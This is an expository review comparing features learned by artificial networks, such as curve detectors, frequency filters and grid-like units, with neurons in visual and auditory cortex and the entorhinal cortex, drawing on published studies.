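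The units detect curves reliably on average, but in these drawings, changes in orientation or radius that a person can barely see sometimes shifted the units' activity by several standard deviations.

### Reading the weights and rebuilding the circuit

All the experiments so far study the network as a physiologist would study a brain, but researchers can also read a network's weights. Each curve unit has a 5 by 5 grid of weights for each type of unit in the previous layer, and the grid shows where activity of that type excites or inhibits the curve unit.

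The layer before mixed3b already contains cruder curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that the weights connecting a crude detector to a full one of the same orientation are positive along an arc and slightly negative or zero around it. The full detector therefore adds up evidence from smaller curves that touch its curve at each point. The weights from crude detectors with the opposing orientation are negative along the arc. The pattern rotates with the full detector's preferred orientation, so the ten units do the same computation at ten angles.

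In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account strictly by using it to set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, without training. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-made units responded approximately as the learned units in InceptionV1 do, so the procedure is sufficient to produce the main response. InceptionV1 also contains many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues could not explain, and a match on drawn curves does not show that those weights are unimportant for photographs.

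The ten units left gaps at some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. For mixed3b, the list had eight times as many directions as the layer had units. Gorton found additional curve features that fill gaps in the family, and understandable features that previously puzzling units contribute to. The original set of curve detectors was therefore correct but incomplete, because it included only curves that have their own unit.

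### Curvature in area V4

V4 is an area of the primate visual cortex midway between V1 and the regions that respond to whole objects. Many of its neurons respond to a certain curvature at a certain position on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil and colleagues tested AlexNet for the same selectivity by recording the responses of 22,096 of its units to 362 simple white shapes, which Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor had designed to study V4 neurons in macaques.

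They fitted each unit with a model that physiologists use for V4. For a point on the outline with curvature *c* at the angle *a* around the shape's centre, the model computes

exp(−(c − μ_c)²/2σ_c²) × exp(−(a − μ_a)²/2σ_a²)

where μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and angle, and σ_c and σ_a set the tolerance for each. One unit in AlexNet's second layer preferred sharp points at 135 degrees, the upper left, with a tolerance of 23 degrees. Turning such a point by 23 degrees lowers the model's value from 1 to 0.61. Across the 362 shapes, the fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the unit's responses, which is as good as for well-fitted V4 neurons.

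Even so, this unit was a poor match for a V4 neuron, which keeps its preferences when a shape moves. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded strongly, but to different shapes. In photographs, it responded most to lines of one orientation. It had scored well because shapes with a point at the upper left also have long edges in that orientation. Only AlexNet's last four layers typically matched V4 in keeping their preferences when shapes moved.

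The best match overall was a unit in the seventh of the eight layers. It had a correlation of 0.77 with the curvature model and scored 0.91 for tolerance to position, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A hypothetical neuron that combines the best values recorded in V4 would score 0.80 and 0.97. But in photographs, the layer-seven unit responded best to starfish and upright, rabbit-like ears. Photographs generally excited the late layers several times as strongly as the plain shapes did. The V4-like units in the middle layers more often responded to parts of an object's boundary, such as the rounded lower edge of a pale dog's paw.

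Pospisil and colleagues also found the best-fitting AlexNet unit for each of 109 V4 neurons and tested whether it or the curvature model predicted the neuron's responses better. The curvature model did better for 56 neurons and the unit for 53, but only 21 of the differences were statistically significant. Units that nobody designed to model V4 thus do about as well as a formula that physiologists designed for that area, and for most neurons the two explain the same part of the response.

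This evidence concerns AlexNet. The link between V4 and InceptionV1's ten curve units is less direct. V4 neurons and curve units both respond to curvature, but the V4 model includes the curve's position on the outline of a whole object, while a curve unit responds to a suitable curve anywhere in its receptive field. Cammarata and colleagues mention another similarity, which they call weak evidence. The curve units respond slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve, and a team searching for the images that most excited a macaque V4 neuron obtained a circular shape with lines sticking out of it.

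### High-low frequency detectors

Physiologists knew about curvature-tuned neurons before anyone examined the units in InceptionV1. A feature that researchers found first in a network and later in a brain would be better evidence that both had reached the same solution, because the researchers studying the network would not have known to look for it. High-low frequency detectors are the main candidate.

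Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark alternations per unit of distance, so fine texture has a high frequency and a smooth or blurred surface has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 units in InceptionV1, in the layer before its curve detectors. Each unit responds to high frequency on one side of its receptive field and low frequency on the other. Photographs that excite these units typically show a sharp, textured object, such as the latticework of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird, against a blurred background. The text of a watermark can also excite them, so they are not simply boundary detectors. On artificial patterns, each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 covered the full circle.

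The weights again explain the detectors' response. The earlier units that feed these detectors fall into two groups, one that responds to fine textures in general and one that responds to coarse textures. The fine-texture group excites each detector on one side and inhibits it on the other, and the coarse-texture group has nearly the opposite pattern of weights. In the next layer, eight of the 20 units most strongly connected to these detectors help find boundaries. Similar detectors appear in several other image networks.

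Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that some neuroscientists had suggested these detectors might also exist in biology. They said that finding them there would be extremely strong evidence for universality, the claim that different systems develop the same features.

### Two-part receptive fields in mice

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, report neurons that resemble these detectors. *Nature Neuroscience* published the peer-reviewed version in February 2026 as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

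The study looks for invariance, meaning the changes to an image that leave a neuron's response high. The classic example is the complex cell of V1, which Hubel and Wiesel described in 1962. A simple cell responds to a Gabor pattern with one particular phase φ, while a complex cell responds to the same orientation and stripe width at any phase. To find other invariances without guessing them in advance, Ding and colleagues worked in four steps:

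- They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs and recorded thousands of V1 neurons by imaging the calcium signals that accompany their activity.
- They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. On new photographs, the median correlation between prediction and response was 0.71, after a correction for noise in the neurons.
- For each neuron, they searched the model for the most exciting image and then for 20 more images that differed from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while keeping the predicted response at 85% of the maximum or higher.
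- The next day, they showed these images to the same neurons in the living animal.

Some neurons behaved like simple cells, and their 20 images were nearly identical. A few behaved like complex cells. Many others had receptive fields with two parts. One part responded to a fine texture in any position, so the images showed different pieces of the same texture there. The other part required a fixed coarse pattern. The border between the parts tended to follow the boundaries of objects in photographs that strongly excited the neuron.

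The recordings from living animals supported the model's predictions. For one example neuron, two of ten images produced responses significantly below the 85% level, and only one did after a correction for multiple comparisons. The images came from an artificial network, so without these recordings they might have shown only what excites the model. The recordings can't reveal invariances that the search missed. In the model, only 0.006% of 41 million patches from photographs of natural scenes reached the 85% level.

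The preprint's abstract states that similar patterns of high and low frequency also strongly activate certain artificial units. The preferred stimuli match, but the invariances match less well, so the features are similar but not the same. In InceptionV1, both halves of a high-low frequency detector draw on general texture detectors, and neither half requires a fixed pattern. In the mouse, only the fine half tolerates shifts, while the coarse half requires a particular pattern in a particular place.

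How the brain uses these neurons is also an inference. In a University of Göttingen press release, Andreas Tolias, one of the study's leaders, explains that classic V1 cells respond to edges in brightness and the two-part neurons to edges in texture or spatial frequency, which are the signals needed to separate an object from its background. The two parts line up with object boundaries, which is consistent with this role. To show that the mouse relies on these neurons to separate objects, researchers would need to disturb them in an experiment.

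### From shapes to objects

Units deeper in InceptionV1 are harder to label. In photographs, one unit in the layer after mixed3b responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Without that evidence, it looks like a curve detector with confusing secondary responses. Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles, but admit that this is a judgement.

Some later units respond to parts of animals. Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1 recognises a dog's head in different poses. Over three layers, one set of units responds to heads that face left and a mirrored set to heads that face right, and each set inhibits the other. A later unit is excited by both sets, so it responds to either pose. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had found this orderly solution, because the network could have simply detected eyes, fur and a snout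 in any arrangement.

The same network also has a unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Visualising the unit produces recognisable parts of each, but no feature that they share. An experimenter who had tested the unit only with images of animals would have concluded that it detects cats.

### Multimodal units and concept cells

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues described neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person or place across very different pictures. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes surgically implanted to find the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman and her written name. Such neurons later became known as concept cells.

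Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported similar units in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They examined CLIP, a network OpenAI had trained to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. One unit near the end of CLIP's image-processing part responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, and images of the word "spider".

The resemblance is real, but in CLIP's case it has a simpler explanation. CLIP is trained to give similar codes to a picture and the words that describe it, and many of its training images contain writing. A classifier with 1,000 fixed categories is not trained to connect a face with a name. The patients had also learned which name belongs to which face. But the neurons that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded are in the medial temporal lobe, a region essential for memory, and not in the visual cortex, so they are a poor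 guide to what vision alone produces.

The patients saw roughly a hundred pictures in a screening session, so a neuron that responded to one actress might also have responded to many people they were never shown. Goh and colleagues, by contrast, could search a very large image collection for anything that activated an artificial unit, and they found that many units respond to a cluster of related things.

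Mixing words and pictures can cause CLIP to misclassify objects. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A person reads the label and still sees an apple, so whatever similarities concept cells have to CLIP's units, the brain and CLIP use the information from them differently.

### Faces after training

Humans and macaques have patches of visual cortex whose neurons respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Katharina Dobs and colleagues asked whether a similar separation arises in artificial networks. They trained one network to identify faces, another to categorise objects and a third to do both. The first two did poorly on the task they weren't trained for, while the third did well on both.

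Dobs and colleagues then removed filters from the third network. Removing the filters that mattered most for faces damaged face recognition far more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects did the reverse. The network had therefore divided its later layers between the two tasks, though its architecture did not require this. Networks trained on other categories also separated their tasks, to varying degrees.

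The training labels included the identities of faces, so the network had to develop features that distinguish them. But nobody specified that these features should use largely different filters from those for objects, so the result is evidence about this separation more than about the existence of face features.

### Faces and numbers without training

In 2021, Seungdae Baek and colleagues reported that some units in an untrained version of AlexNet, with random weights, respond more strongly to faces than to other kinds of image. They also found units selective for other objects.

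Khaled Nasr and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network trained to classify objects contains units tuned to the number of dots in a picture, although its task did not involve counting. Two years later, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number-tuned units in an untrained network. They traced the tuning to units in earlier layers whose activity rises or falls with the number of dots.

A small example shows how little this takes. Suppose that one earlier unit has the activity max(0, n − 4) when the picture contains *n* dots, and another has max(0, 4 − n). If both inhibit a later unit with a weight of −1, and that unit's constant is 10, its activity is

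10 − max(0, n − 4) − max(0, 4 − n)

This gives 7 for one dot, 10 for four dots and 6 for eight, so the unit is tuned to the number four. Among many thousands of units with random weights, some will receive a roughly suitable combination by chance. Random weights can also produce units that respond to faces, since pictures of faces share a general layout and some random filters will happen to fit it.

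These findings show that a unit can pass a statistical test for selectivity without having learned that selectivity. Training still matters, because an untrained unit can pass the same test with a much weaker or less stable response. Pospisil and colleagues measured the difference for curvature. In AlexNet with random weights, about 14% of the units had a correlation above 0.5 with the V4 model, but none reached the highest values found in the trained network or in V4. The untrained network fell even further short in tolerance to position. Some curvature tuning thus comes from the architecture and chance, but the strong and stable tuning that resembles the best V4 neurons appeared only after training. The removal experiment by Dobs and colleagues is a stricter test still, since a filter passes only if the network's performance depends on it.

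## Frequency filters in sound networks and the auditory system

The ear separates sound into frequency bands before any signal reaches the brain. Independent component analysis (ICA) and networks trained on raw sound also learn frequency filters. But engineers build the frequency filters into many sound networks, and the resemblance of those filters to the ear is not evidence about learning.

### The cochlea, gammatone filters and the mel scale

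The cochlea is a coiled, fluid-filled tube in the inner ear, with the basilar membrane running along it. Sound sends a wave along the membrane. High frequencies move it most near the entrance, where it is narrow and stiff, and low frequencies move it most towards the far end, where it is wider and more flexible. Hair cells convert this motion into signals, so each fibre of the auditory nerve responds best to the frequency of the place where it starts. This frequency falls by roughly the same factor with each equal step away from the entrance. The membrane therefore works like a filterbank, a set of filters that each pass one band of frequencies. Unlike a simple filterbank, the living cochlea also amplifies the wave.

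Engineers often model one place on the membrane with a gammatone filter. Its response at time *t* after a click is

g(t) = a t³ e^(−2πbt) cos(2πft + φ)

where *f* is the centre frequency, *b* sets the bandwidth, *a* the strength and φ the phase. The factor t³ makes the response build up and the exponential makes it die away. If *b* is 125 Hz, the response is largest 3.8 milliseconds after the click, and it fades more slowly than it rose. A Gabor filter, by contrast, rises and fades symmetrically. Lostanlen, Haider and colleagues (2023), in *Fitting Auditory Filterbanks with Multiresolution Neural Networks*, describe gammatones as a good approximation to the measured filters of the human basilar membrane.

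The mel scale concerns perception. It comes from tests in which listeners judged which frequencies sounded equally far apart, and a common formula for it is

m = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

On the mel scale, 1,000 Hz corresponds to 1,000 mel, and about 3,430 Hz to 2,000 mel. Speech recognisers have long used filters spaced evenly on this scale, so for sound up to 8,000 Hz, half of the filters lie below about 1,770 Hz. *Low-Level Physiological Implications of End-to-End Learning of Speech Recognition* (Coppieters de Gibson and Garner, 2022) explains that the Greenwood scale instead follows the positions of the hair cells along the basilar membrane.

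### ICA on speech, animal calls and environmental sounds

In 2002 Michael Lewicki tested whether efficient coding could explain the tuning of auditory nerve fibres. He ran ICA on human speech, animal vocalisations, and environmental sounds that no animal makes. Each input was an 8-millisecond (128-sample) piece of a recording, and ICA returned 128 filters. Lewicki compared their tuning with that of nerve fibres in cats.

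The comparison used a measure of sharpness called Q10, which is a filter's centre frequency divided by its bandwidth 10 decibels below the peak. The way Q10 changes with frequency distinguishes different kinds of code. Here are three imaginary filterbanks, each with a bandwidth of 500 Hz at 1,000 Hz:

| Centre frequency | Q10 if all bandwidths are equal | Q10 if bandwidth grows with frequency | Q10 if bandwidth grows with the square root of frequency |
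|---|---|---|---|
| 250 Hz | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 Hz | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4,000 Hz | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Animal vocalisations gave filters close to the first pattern, that of a Fourier transform, which describes sound using sine waves that last the whole segment. Environmental sounds gave filters close to the second, that of a wavelet transform, whose filters get shorter as their frequency rises. The cat fibres lie between the two (last column). When Lewicki combined animal and environmental sounds, the filters followed the same trend as the fibres, which neither class of sound had produced alone.

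The filters differ in length because the sounds do. An animal call is mostly a sustained mixture of tones, which a few long waves can describe. The crack of a twig lasts only a moment, so short filters describe it better. A short filter also has a wide band, because a brief stretch of sound contains too few cycles to distinguish neighbouring frequencies. PCA would not have revealed this difference, because its components are approximately sine waves for any class of sound, as they are for photographs.

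Speech alone also gave filters that matched the cat fibres well. Speech is itself a mixture, since vowels resemble animal calls and many consonants are brief or noisy. Cats' ears didn't evolve to hear human speech, and Lewicki and a colleague later proposed that speech may have adapted to the way mammals hear. The result for the combined sounds is harder to interpret, because it depends on their proportions, and no one knows what mixture shaped mammalian hearing.

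Lewicki's speech sample was about four minutes of American English. Stilp and Assgari (2015), in *Languages across the world are efficiently coded by the auditory system*, repeated the analysis on 15 other languages, including Mandarin, Xhosa, Tagalog and Tahitian, using about ten minutes of speech for most of them. The filters started as single samples with no preferred frequency, and ten runs per language gave very similar results. In all 15 languages, Q10 rose with frequency at a rate comparable to that found in two sets of measurements from cat auditory nerve fibres.

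Stilp and Assgari compared the trends by eye, and some languages fitted less well. The rise was notably steeper for Swedish, and the filters for Tagalog, Urhobo and Vietnamese were more scattered. Five languages, including Swedish, had recordings of only one talker each, and Lewicki had already noticed that ICA adapts to the talker's voice in such cases.

In several languages, especially those with many talkers, the filters were also sharper than the cat fibres at every frequency. Stilp and Assgari suggest that human ears may also be more sharply tuned than cats' ears, citing estimates based on the faint sounds that ears emit. Other researchers dispute those estimates, so the cat data are better evidence for the trend across frequencies than for the exact sharpness in humans.

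### Filters learned from raw waveforms

Unlike ICA, a speech recogniser has no objective that refers to its filters. Zeghidour, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Fully Convolutional Speech Recognition*, trained a network to turn the raw waveform into letters. Its first main layer has 40 or 80 filters, each 25 milliseconds long, with random initial weights. The next steps are mostly fixed and copy the usual mel processing. The network squares the magnitude of each filter's output, averages it over 25-millisecond windows spaced 10 milliseconds apart, and takes the logarithm. The designers therefore chose to have the network measure the energy each filter lets through, but left training to determine which frequencies each filter passes and whether it passes a single band at all.

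After training, Zeghidour and colleagues calculated each filter's power at every frequency and took the peak as its centre frequency. Most filters had their power concentrated around this peak, with some additional response at high frequencies. The centre frequencies were spaced much like those of a mel filterbank, closer together at low frequencies than at high ones, but were skewed significantly more towards low frequencies. The spacing was similar whether the networks were trained on 80 hours of read Wall Street Journal text or 1,000 hours of audiobooks, and whether they had 40 or 80 filters.

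The random starting weights contained no auditory scale, so this agreement is good evidence that the spacing comes from the task and the sounds. The evidence covers only English speech and one design of the first layers. Zeghidour and colleagues also point to similar spacings in earlier networks, but those were based on gammatone filters, so they are weaker evidence.

The learned filters also improved recognition of the harder audiobook recordings, where the word error rate fell from 11.92% with 40 mel filters to 11.24% with 40 learned ones. On clean recordings it barely changed, from 3.45% to 3.44%. Zeghidour and colleagues conclude that the mel scale is suboptimal for speech recognition. But the learned filters differ from mel filters in shape as well as centre frequency, so the improvement might not come from how the filters are spaced in frequency.

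Two well-known alternatives, SincNet and LEAF, provide weaker evidence of emergence. Every SincNet filter passes one rectangular band, and training can adjust only the band's lower edge and width. Every LEAF filter is a Gabor function. Lostanlen and colleagues point out that both start on the mel scale, so their first layers would look auditory even if training changed nothing. When Lostanlen and colleagues trained a LEAF-style layer to imitate other filterbanks, it barely moved from its starting point. Their own network learned gammatone-like filters from random weights, but only because they trained it to copy a gammatone filterbank.

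Coppieters de Gibson and Garner ran a better test by varying the starting point. They trained versions of SincNet with 30 filters that started on different auditory scales, and measured how far the centre frequencies of the narrow filters ended up from each scale. A network that started on the Greenwood scale ended 0.0037 from the mel scale and 0.0116 from Greenwood, so it had clearly moved towards mel. A network that started on the ERB scale, which is based on the bandwidths of human hearing, also ended closer to mel (0.0030) than to ERB (0.0055). But it was about as close to the Bark scale (0.0029), which has a similar basis, so this run isn't evidence for mel over Bark. Coppieters de Gibson and Garner conclude that the filters tend towards the mel scale from any start. Zeghidour and colleagues instead found that freely shaped filters leaned towards low frequencies.

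SincNet also learned wide filters, which the cochlea is not known to have. Even in networks with only 30 filters, some widened until they covered bands that several narrow ones already covered. A network with 30 fixed narrow filters got 18.0% of speech sounds wrong, and adding 16 fixed wide ones lowered this to 17.7%. The number of filters doesn't explain the gain, because a network with 40 fixed narrow filters got 18.3% wrong.

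Coppieters de Gibson and Garner suspected that the network needed wide filters because the next step keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, which makes narrow filters hard to combine later. Postponing this step lowered the error from 17.5% to 16.8% in a network whose filters could change, but some wide filters remained. They suggest that the brain might combine narrow bands at a later stage, but nobody has tested this.

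### Speech, music and the auditory cortex

For layers beyond the first, researchers mostly compare sound networks with the auditory cortex using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of brain tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. These comparisons can therefore test whether a network's activity predicts voxel responses, or whether the network and the cortex represent sounds with a similar geometry, but they can't show that a single unit is tuned like a single neuron.

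In 2018 Alexander Kell and colleagues trained a network to recognise words in background noise and to classify music by genre. Its early layers served both tasks, and it then split into a branch for each. They chose this architecture for its performance on the two tasks, without using brain data. The network's activity predicted eight people's fMRI responses to 165 everyday sounds substantially better than a standard model built from hand-designed filters did. Its middle layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, the first cortical area to process sound, and its deeper layers best predicted responses in the surrounding areas.

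In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) tested whether this holds for other networks. They used nine published models, built for tasks such as speech recognition, sound captioning and speaker separation, and ten networks of their own. For these ten, they trained each of two architectures in five ways: to recognise words, speakers, everyday sounds or musical genres, or the first three together. The brain data came from Kell and colleagues' earlier work and from another 20 people who heard the same 165 sounds. For each voxel, Tuckute and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of a layer's units on 83 sounds and tested it on the other 82.

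Fifteen of the 19 models predicted auditory cortex responses better than the hand-designed filters did. All ten of the researchers' own networks beat the filters, but four of the nine published models did not, and some of those four did substantially worse. The published models differ in architecture, task and training data all at once, so the comparison can't show why those four failed. Still, it shows that a network can perform an auditory task well without predicting auditory cortex responses well.

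As a control, Tuckute and colleagues shuffled the weights within each stage of every model, which preserves the architecture and the range of weights but removes the structure learned in training. Every shuffled model predicted brain responses less accurately than its trained version, and none did better than the hand-designed filters. Shuffling also eliminated the match between middle layers and primary cortex, and between deeper layers and the surrounding areas, so the depth of a layer does not explain that match.

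Earlier work had broken the fMRI responses down into six components, using a method that, like ICA, looks for non-Gaussian values. Two mainly reflect sound frequency, and three others respond selectively to pitch, speech and music. The shuffled control models, however, still predicted the two frequency components fairly well. All ten of the researchers' own networks receive their input through a hand-designed model of the cochlea, which separates the frequencies before any learned weights are applied. Training improved predictions most for the pitch, speech and music components.

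Tuckute and colleagues also separated the effect of the task from that of the sounds. In one training set, each clip had labels for a spoken word, its speaker and the background sound. Networks trained on words or speakers generally predicted the speech component of the brain's response best, and those trained on background sounds, which include many kinds of music, predicted the pitch and music components best. Training on all three sets of labels gave the best predictions overall. Since all the networks were trained on the same clips, the labels must have caused these differences.

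When Tuckute and colleagues retrained their word and speaker networks on clean speech, without background noise, the predictions got worse for both tasks, both architectures and both groups of listeners. Even predictions of the pitch and music components got worse. Training with noise may force a network to learn features that the brain also needs, though they tested only this one change to the training sounds.

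None of the models fully explained the brain data. By a measure of geometry, most were slightly closer to the cortex than the hand-designed filters were, but all fell well short of the agreement between one listener and the average of the others. Two sounds that a model represents almost identically also often don't sound like the same thing to a person.

### Better audio models and brain similarity

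Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025), in *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, compared 36 models, including those that Tuckute and colleagues had tested. Most of the added models were self-supervised, which means they learned from unlabelled sound, here by filling in hidden stretches of it. The self-supervised models predicted voxel responses in the same recordings better than the earlier models did, and further training on labelled sounds made no significant difference. Good predictions therefore don't require labels, although labels had made a clear difference to the older networks.

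Pepino and colleagues also scored every model on six tasks involving music, speech and everyday sounds. Models with higher average scores predicted the brain better, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.89 in the two groups of listeners. Four weak models (DCASE2020, MetricGAN, DeepSpeech and SepFormer) account for part of this correlation. Without them it is about 0.7, and when Pepino and colleagues compared geometry instead of predictions, it fell below 0.5.

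The relationship may also arise because training data affects both task performance and brain similarity. Among versions of EnCodecMAE that differed only in their training sounds, the one trained only on clean speech matched the brain considerably less well than those trained on music or mixed sounds. The 165 test sounds were varied, which favours models trained on many kinds of sound. Among the stronger models, performance on the two speech tasks had little or no correlation with brain similarity.

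As EnCodecMAE learned to fill in hidden sounds, the geometry of its representations grew steadily more similar to that of the auditory cortex, although its training objective used no brain data. Early in training, two of its later layers became less similar to the primary auditory cortex but stayed similar to an area behind it. A division between layers like the one Kell and colleagues found can therefore develop without labels for words or music.

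### A frequency map in Topo-Omni

The auditory cortex also has a spatial order, called tonotopy, in which neighbouring places prefer similar frequencies. The units of an ordinary network have no meaningful position, so they can't form such a map. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) gave them positions in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They started with Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a trained model that processes video, sound and text, and added a step after each layer that projects its activity onto a flat sheet. They then trained the result, Topo-Omni, further on 4,364 videos. One part of the objective kept its answers close to those of the original model. The other part, which counted 20 times as much, was

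½ (1 − corr(r, d))

For each pair of nearby units, *r* is the correlation between their responses and *d* is 1/(1 + distance). The term is small when units that are close together respond alike.

Suppose three units stand in a row, and the outer two prefer low frequencies while the middle one prefers high frequencies. The responses of the two low-frequency units have a correlation of 0.8, and each of the other two pairs has a correlation of 0.1. The spatial term is then 1, its worst value. If the middle unit swaps places with one of its neighbours, the term falls to 0.25, although every unit keeps its tuning. Positions on Topo-Omni's sheet are fixed, but training can have a similar effect by changing which mixture of the layer's activity each position receives.

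In the part of Topo-Omni that processes sound, AlKhamissi and colleagues found a map in which neighbouring units prefer similar frequencies. The spatial term in the training objective rewards the map's smoothness, and the model separates all sound into mel frequency bands before the first learned layer. Only the arrangement of units by frequency emerged without being built in, since no part of the objective specifies frequency. This is a modest result, because frequency is already the main axis of the input.

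Training contributes more to the regions selective for speech and voices. The speech region responds less to quilted speech, which is scrambled in a way that keeps the basic acoustic properties of speech but destroys its structure, than to ordinary speech. Mel bands alone would not produce this preference. The region's average responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.69 with those of the human superior temporal gyrus, an area involved in processing speech. But the drop for quilted speech was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the human data came from only six people.

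AlKhamissi and colleagues report that the voice region responds more to words, syllables and sentences than to laughs, sighs, cries and coughs. Those are vocal sounds too, so the region may be selective for speech rather than for voices in general.

The spatial term grouped these units together, but it does not refer to speech or voices. The original model had already learned to process speech before it had a sheet, so its earlier training is the likely source of the selectivity. Results from vision support this division, since a version of Topo-Omni trained without the spatial term reproduced the response profiles of human visual regions about as well as the full model did. AlKhamissi and colleagues also showed that suppressing the face-selective units nearly abolished the model's ability to identify faces. They did not report a similar experiment for the speech and voice regions, so it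 is still unknown whether the model relies on those clusters to understand sound.

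## Grid-like position codes in networks that track movement

Edge filters and frequency filters respond to signals that reach the eye or ear, but grid cells respond to an animal's position, which the brain has to compute because no sense organ measures it directly. Several groups have trained networks to keep track of position and found units with similar tuning. Since 2022, the groups have disagreed about whether this tuning comes from the task itself or from the format in which the networks are trained to report position.

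### Place cells, grid cells and head-direction cells

John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described place cells in 1971. These neurons are in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, and each fires when an animal is at a particular spot or at any of a few scattered spots. A head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular direction, wherever it is.

In 2005, Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. A grid cell fires when the animal is at any of many spots that form a hexagonal lattice across the floor, with each spot equally far from its six nearest neighbours. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only in position. An animal has a handful of modules, and the spacing typically grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one to the next.

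These cell types are the easiest to recognise, but most neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex have no such stereotyped pattern. Nayebi, Attinger and colleagues (2021) point this out in *Explaining heterogeneity in medial entorhinal cortex with task-driven neural networks*, and add that the responses of these other neurons are just as reliable.

To decide whether a neuron or unit is grid-like, researchers divide the arena into small squares and average the cell's or unit's activity in each, which gives a rate map. They then correlate the map with copies of itself shifted by every possible distance and direction, and plot the correlation for each shift. For a hexagonal lattice, the resulting picture looks the same when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees, but not by 30, 90 or 150. The grid score measures this by correlating the picture with rotated copies of itself. A common version takes the lower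 of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees and subtracts the highest of those at 30, 90 and 150. If the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees are 0.9 and 0.8 and the highest of the others is −0.1, the score is 0.9. A square lattice matches itself at 90 degrees, so it gets a negative score.

Researchers choose different cut-offs for the grid score. Nayebi and colleagues counted mouse neurons as grid cells above 0.3, while a later study of networks used 0.8. The score measures only symmetry, so a unit can exceed the cut-off with a triangular pattern that never repeats.

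### Training a network to path integrate

Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's own movements. A rat that runs 3 metres east and then 4 metres north from its nest can work out the direct 5-metre route back without seeing the nest.

To train a network to do this, researchers simulate an animal that wanders around a square arena, often 2.2 metres wide. The network receives the starting position and then, at every time step, only the animal's velocity. Its hidden units also receive their own previous activity, which makes the network recurrent:

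h(t) = f(W h(t−1) + M v(t))

Here h(t) is the activity of the hidden units at time *t*, v(t) is the velocity, W and M are matrices of learned weights, and f is a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative inputs with zero. An output layer computes weighted sums of h(t), and the training objective compares them with a target that encodes the true position. Back-propagation then passes the errors back through the layers and all the earlier time steps, because a mistake early in the walk makes every later position wrong. Only h can carry the position from one step to the next, so a network that succeeds must encode position there.

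The training target can be the animal's pair of coordinates. It can also imitate place cells, in which case the network has many outputs, each with its own centre in the arena. The target for each output is then a bump such as exp(−d²/2σ²), where *d* is the animal's distance from that centre and σ is the width of the bump.

A network trained to output its coordinates needs only two hidden units. One adds each eastward movement to its previous value, and the other does the same for northward movements. If both measure from the south-west corner, their values are never negative, so a rectifying nonlinearity doesn't change them. Each unit's activity rises linearly from one wall to the opposite one. A network can therefore path integrate perfectly without grid-like units, so where they do appear, something besides the task itself must favour them.

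### Early reports of grid-like units

Two groups reported grid-like units in 2018. Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to output coordinates. Some of the hidden units were active on a regular lattice, which was square in square arenas and hexagonal in triangular ones. Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger network with built-in memory gates to output simulated place-cell and head-direction activity. They reported hexagonal patterns in a layer between the recurrent units and the output, and wrote that such representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

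Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (*A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, 2023) later compared the units in Banino's network with smoothed random noise and found that the units' grid scores were no higher than those of the noise. The network also failed outside its training arena. When the simulated animal walked past where a wall had stood, most of the hidden activity froze at the values it had at the wall, whereas real grid cells continue their pattern.

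A simpler network that did not track movement had already produced cleaner hexagonal grids. In 2016, Yedidyah Dordek and colleagues fed simulated place-cell activity into a single layer that learns principal components by an extension of Oja's rule. The units developed square grids. When they did not allow negative weights, which turns the method into nonnegative PCA, the grids became hexagonal.

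In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) trained Dordek's single layer, a plain recurrent network and a gated one like Banino's. The resulting pattern depended on the shape of the place code and hardly at all on the network. A broad Gaussian bump gave square grids in all three. A bump with a negative surround gave patterns that only roughly repeated. With the same bump, preventing negative hidden activity gave regular hexagonal grids.

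In the 2023 paper, the plain recurrent network with nonnegative activity learned many regular hexagonal units. A small penalty on large weights also let it path integrate well beyond the walls of the training arena. When Sorscher and colleagues searched this network for patterns of activity that stay stable while the animal stands still, they found a continuous family of them arranged roughly like the surface of a doughnut. Walking far enough along one of the lattice's axes brings the activity back almost to where it began. Recordings of real grid cells have the same doughnut-shaped structure. Theorists had long built this structure into networks by hand, but this network learned it in training without being designed to have it.

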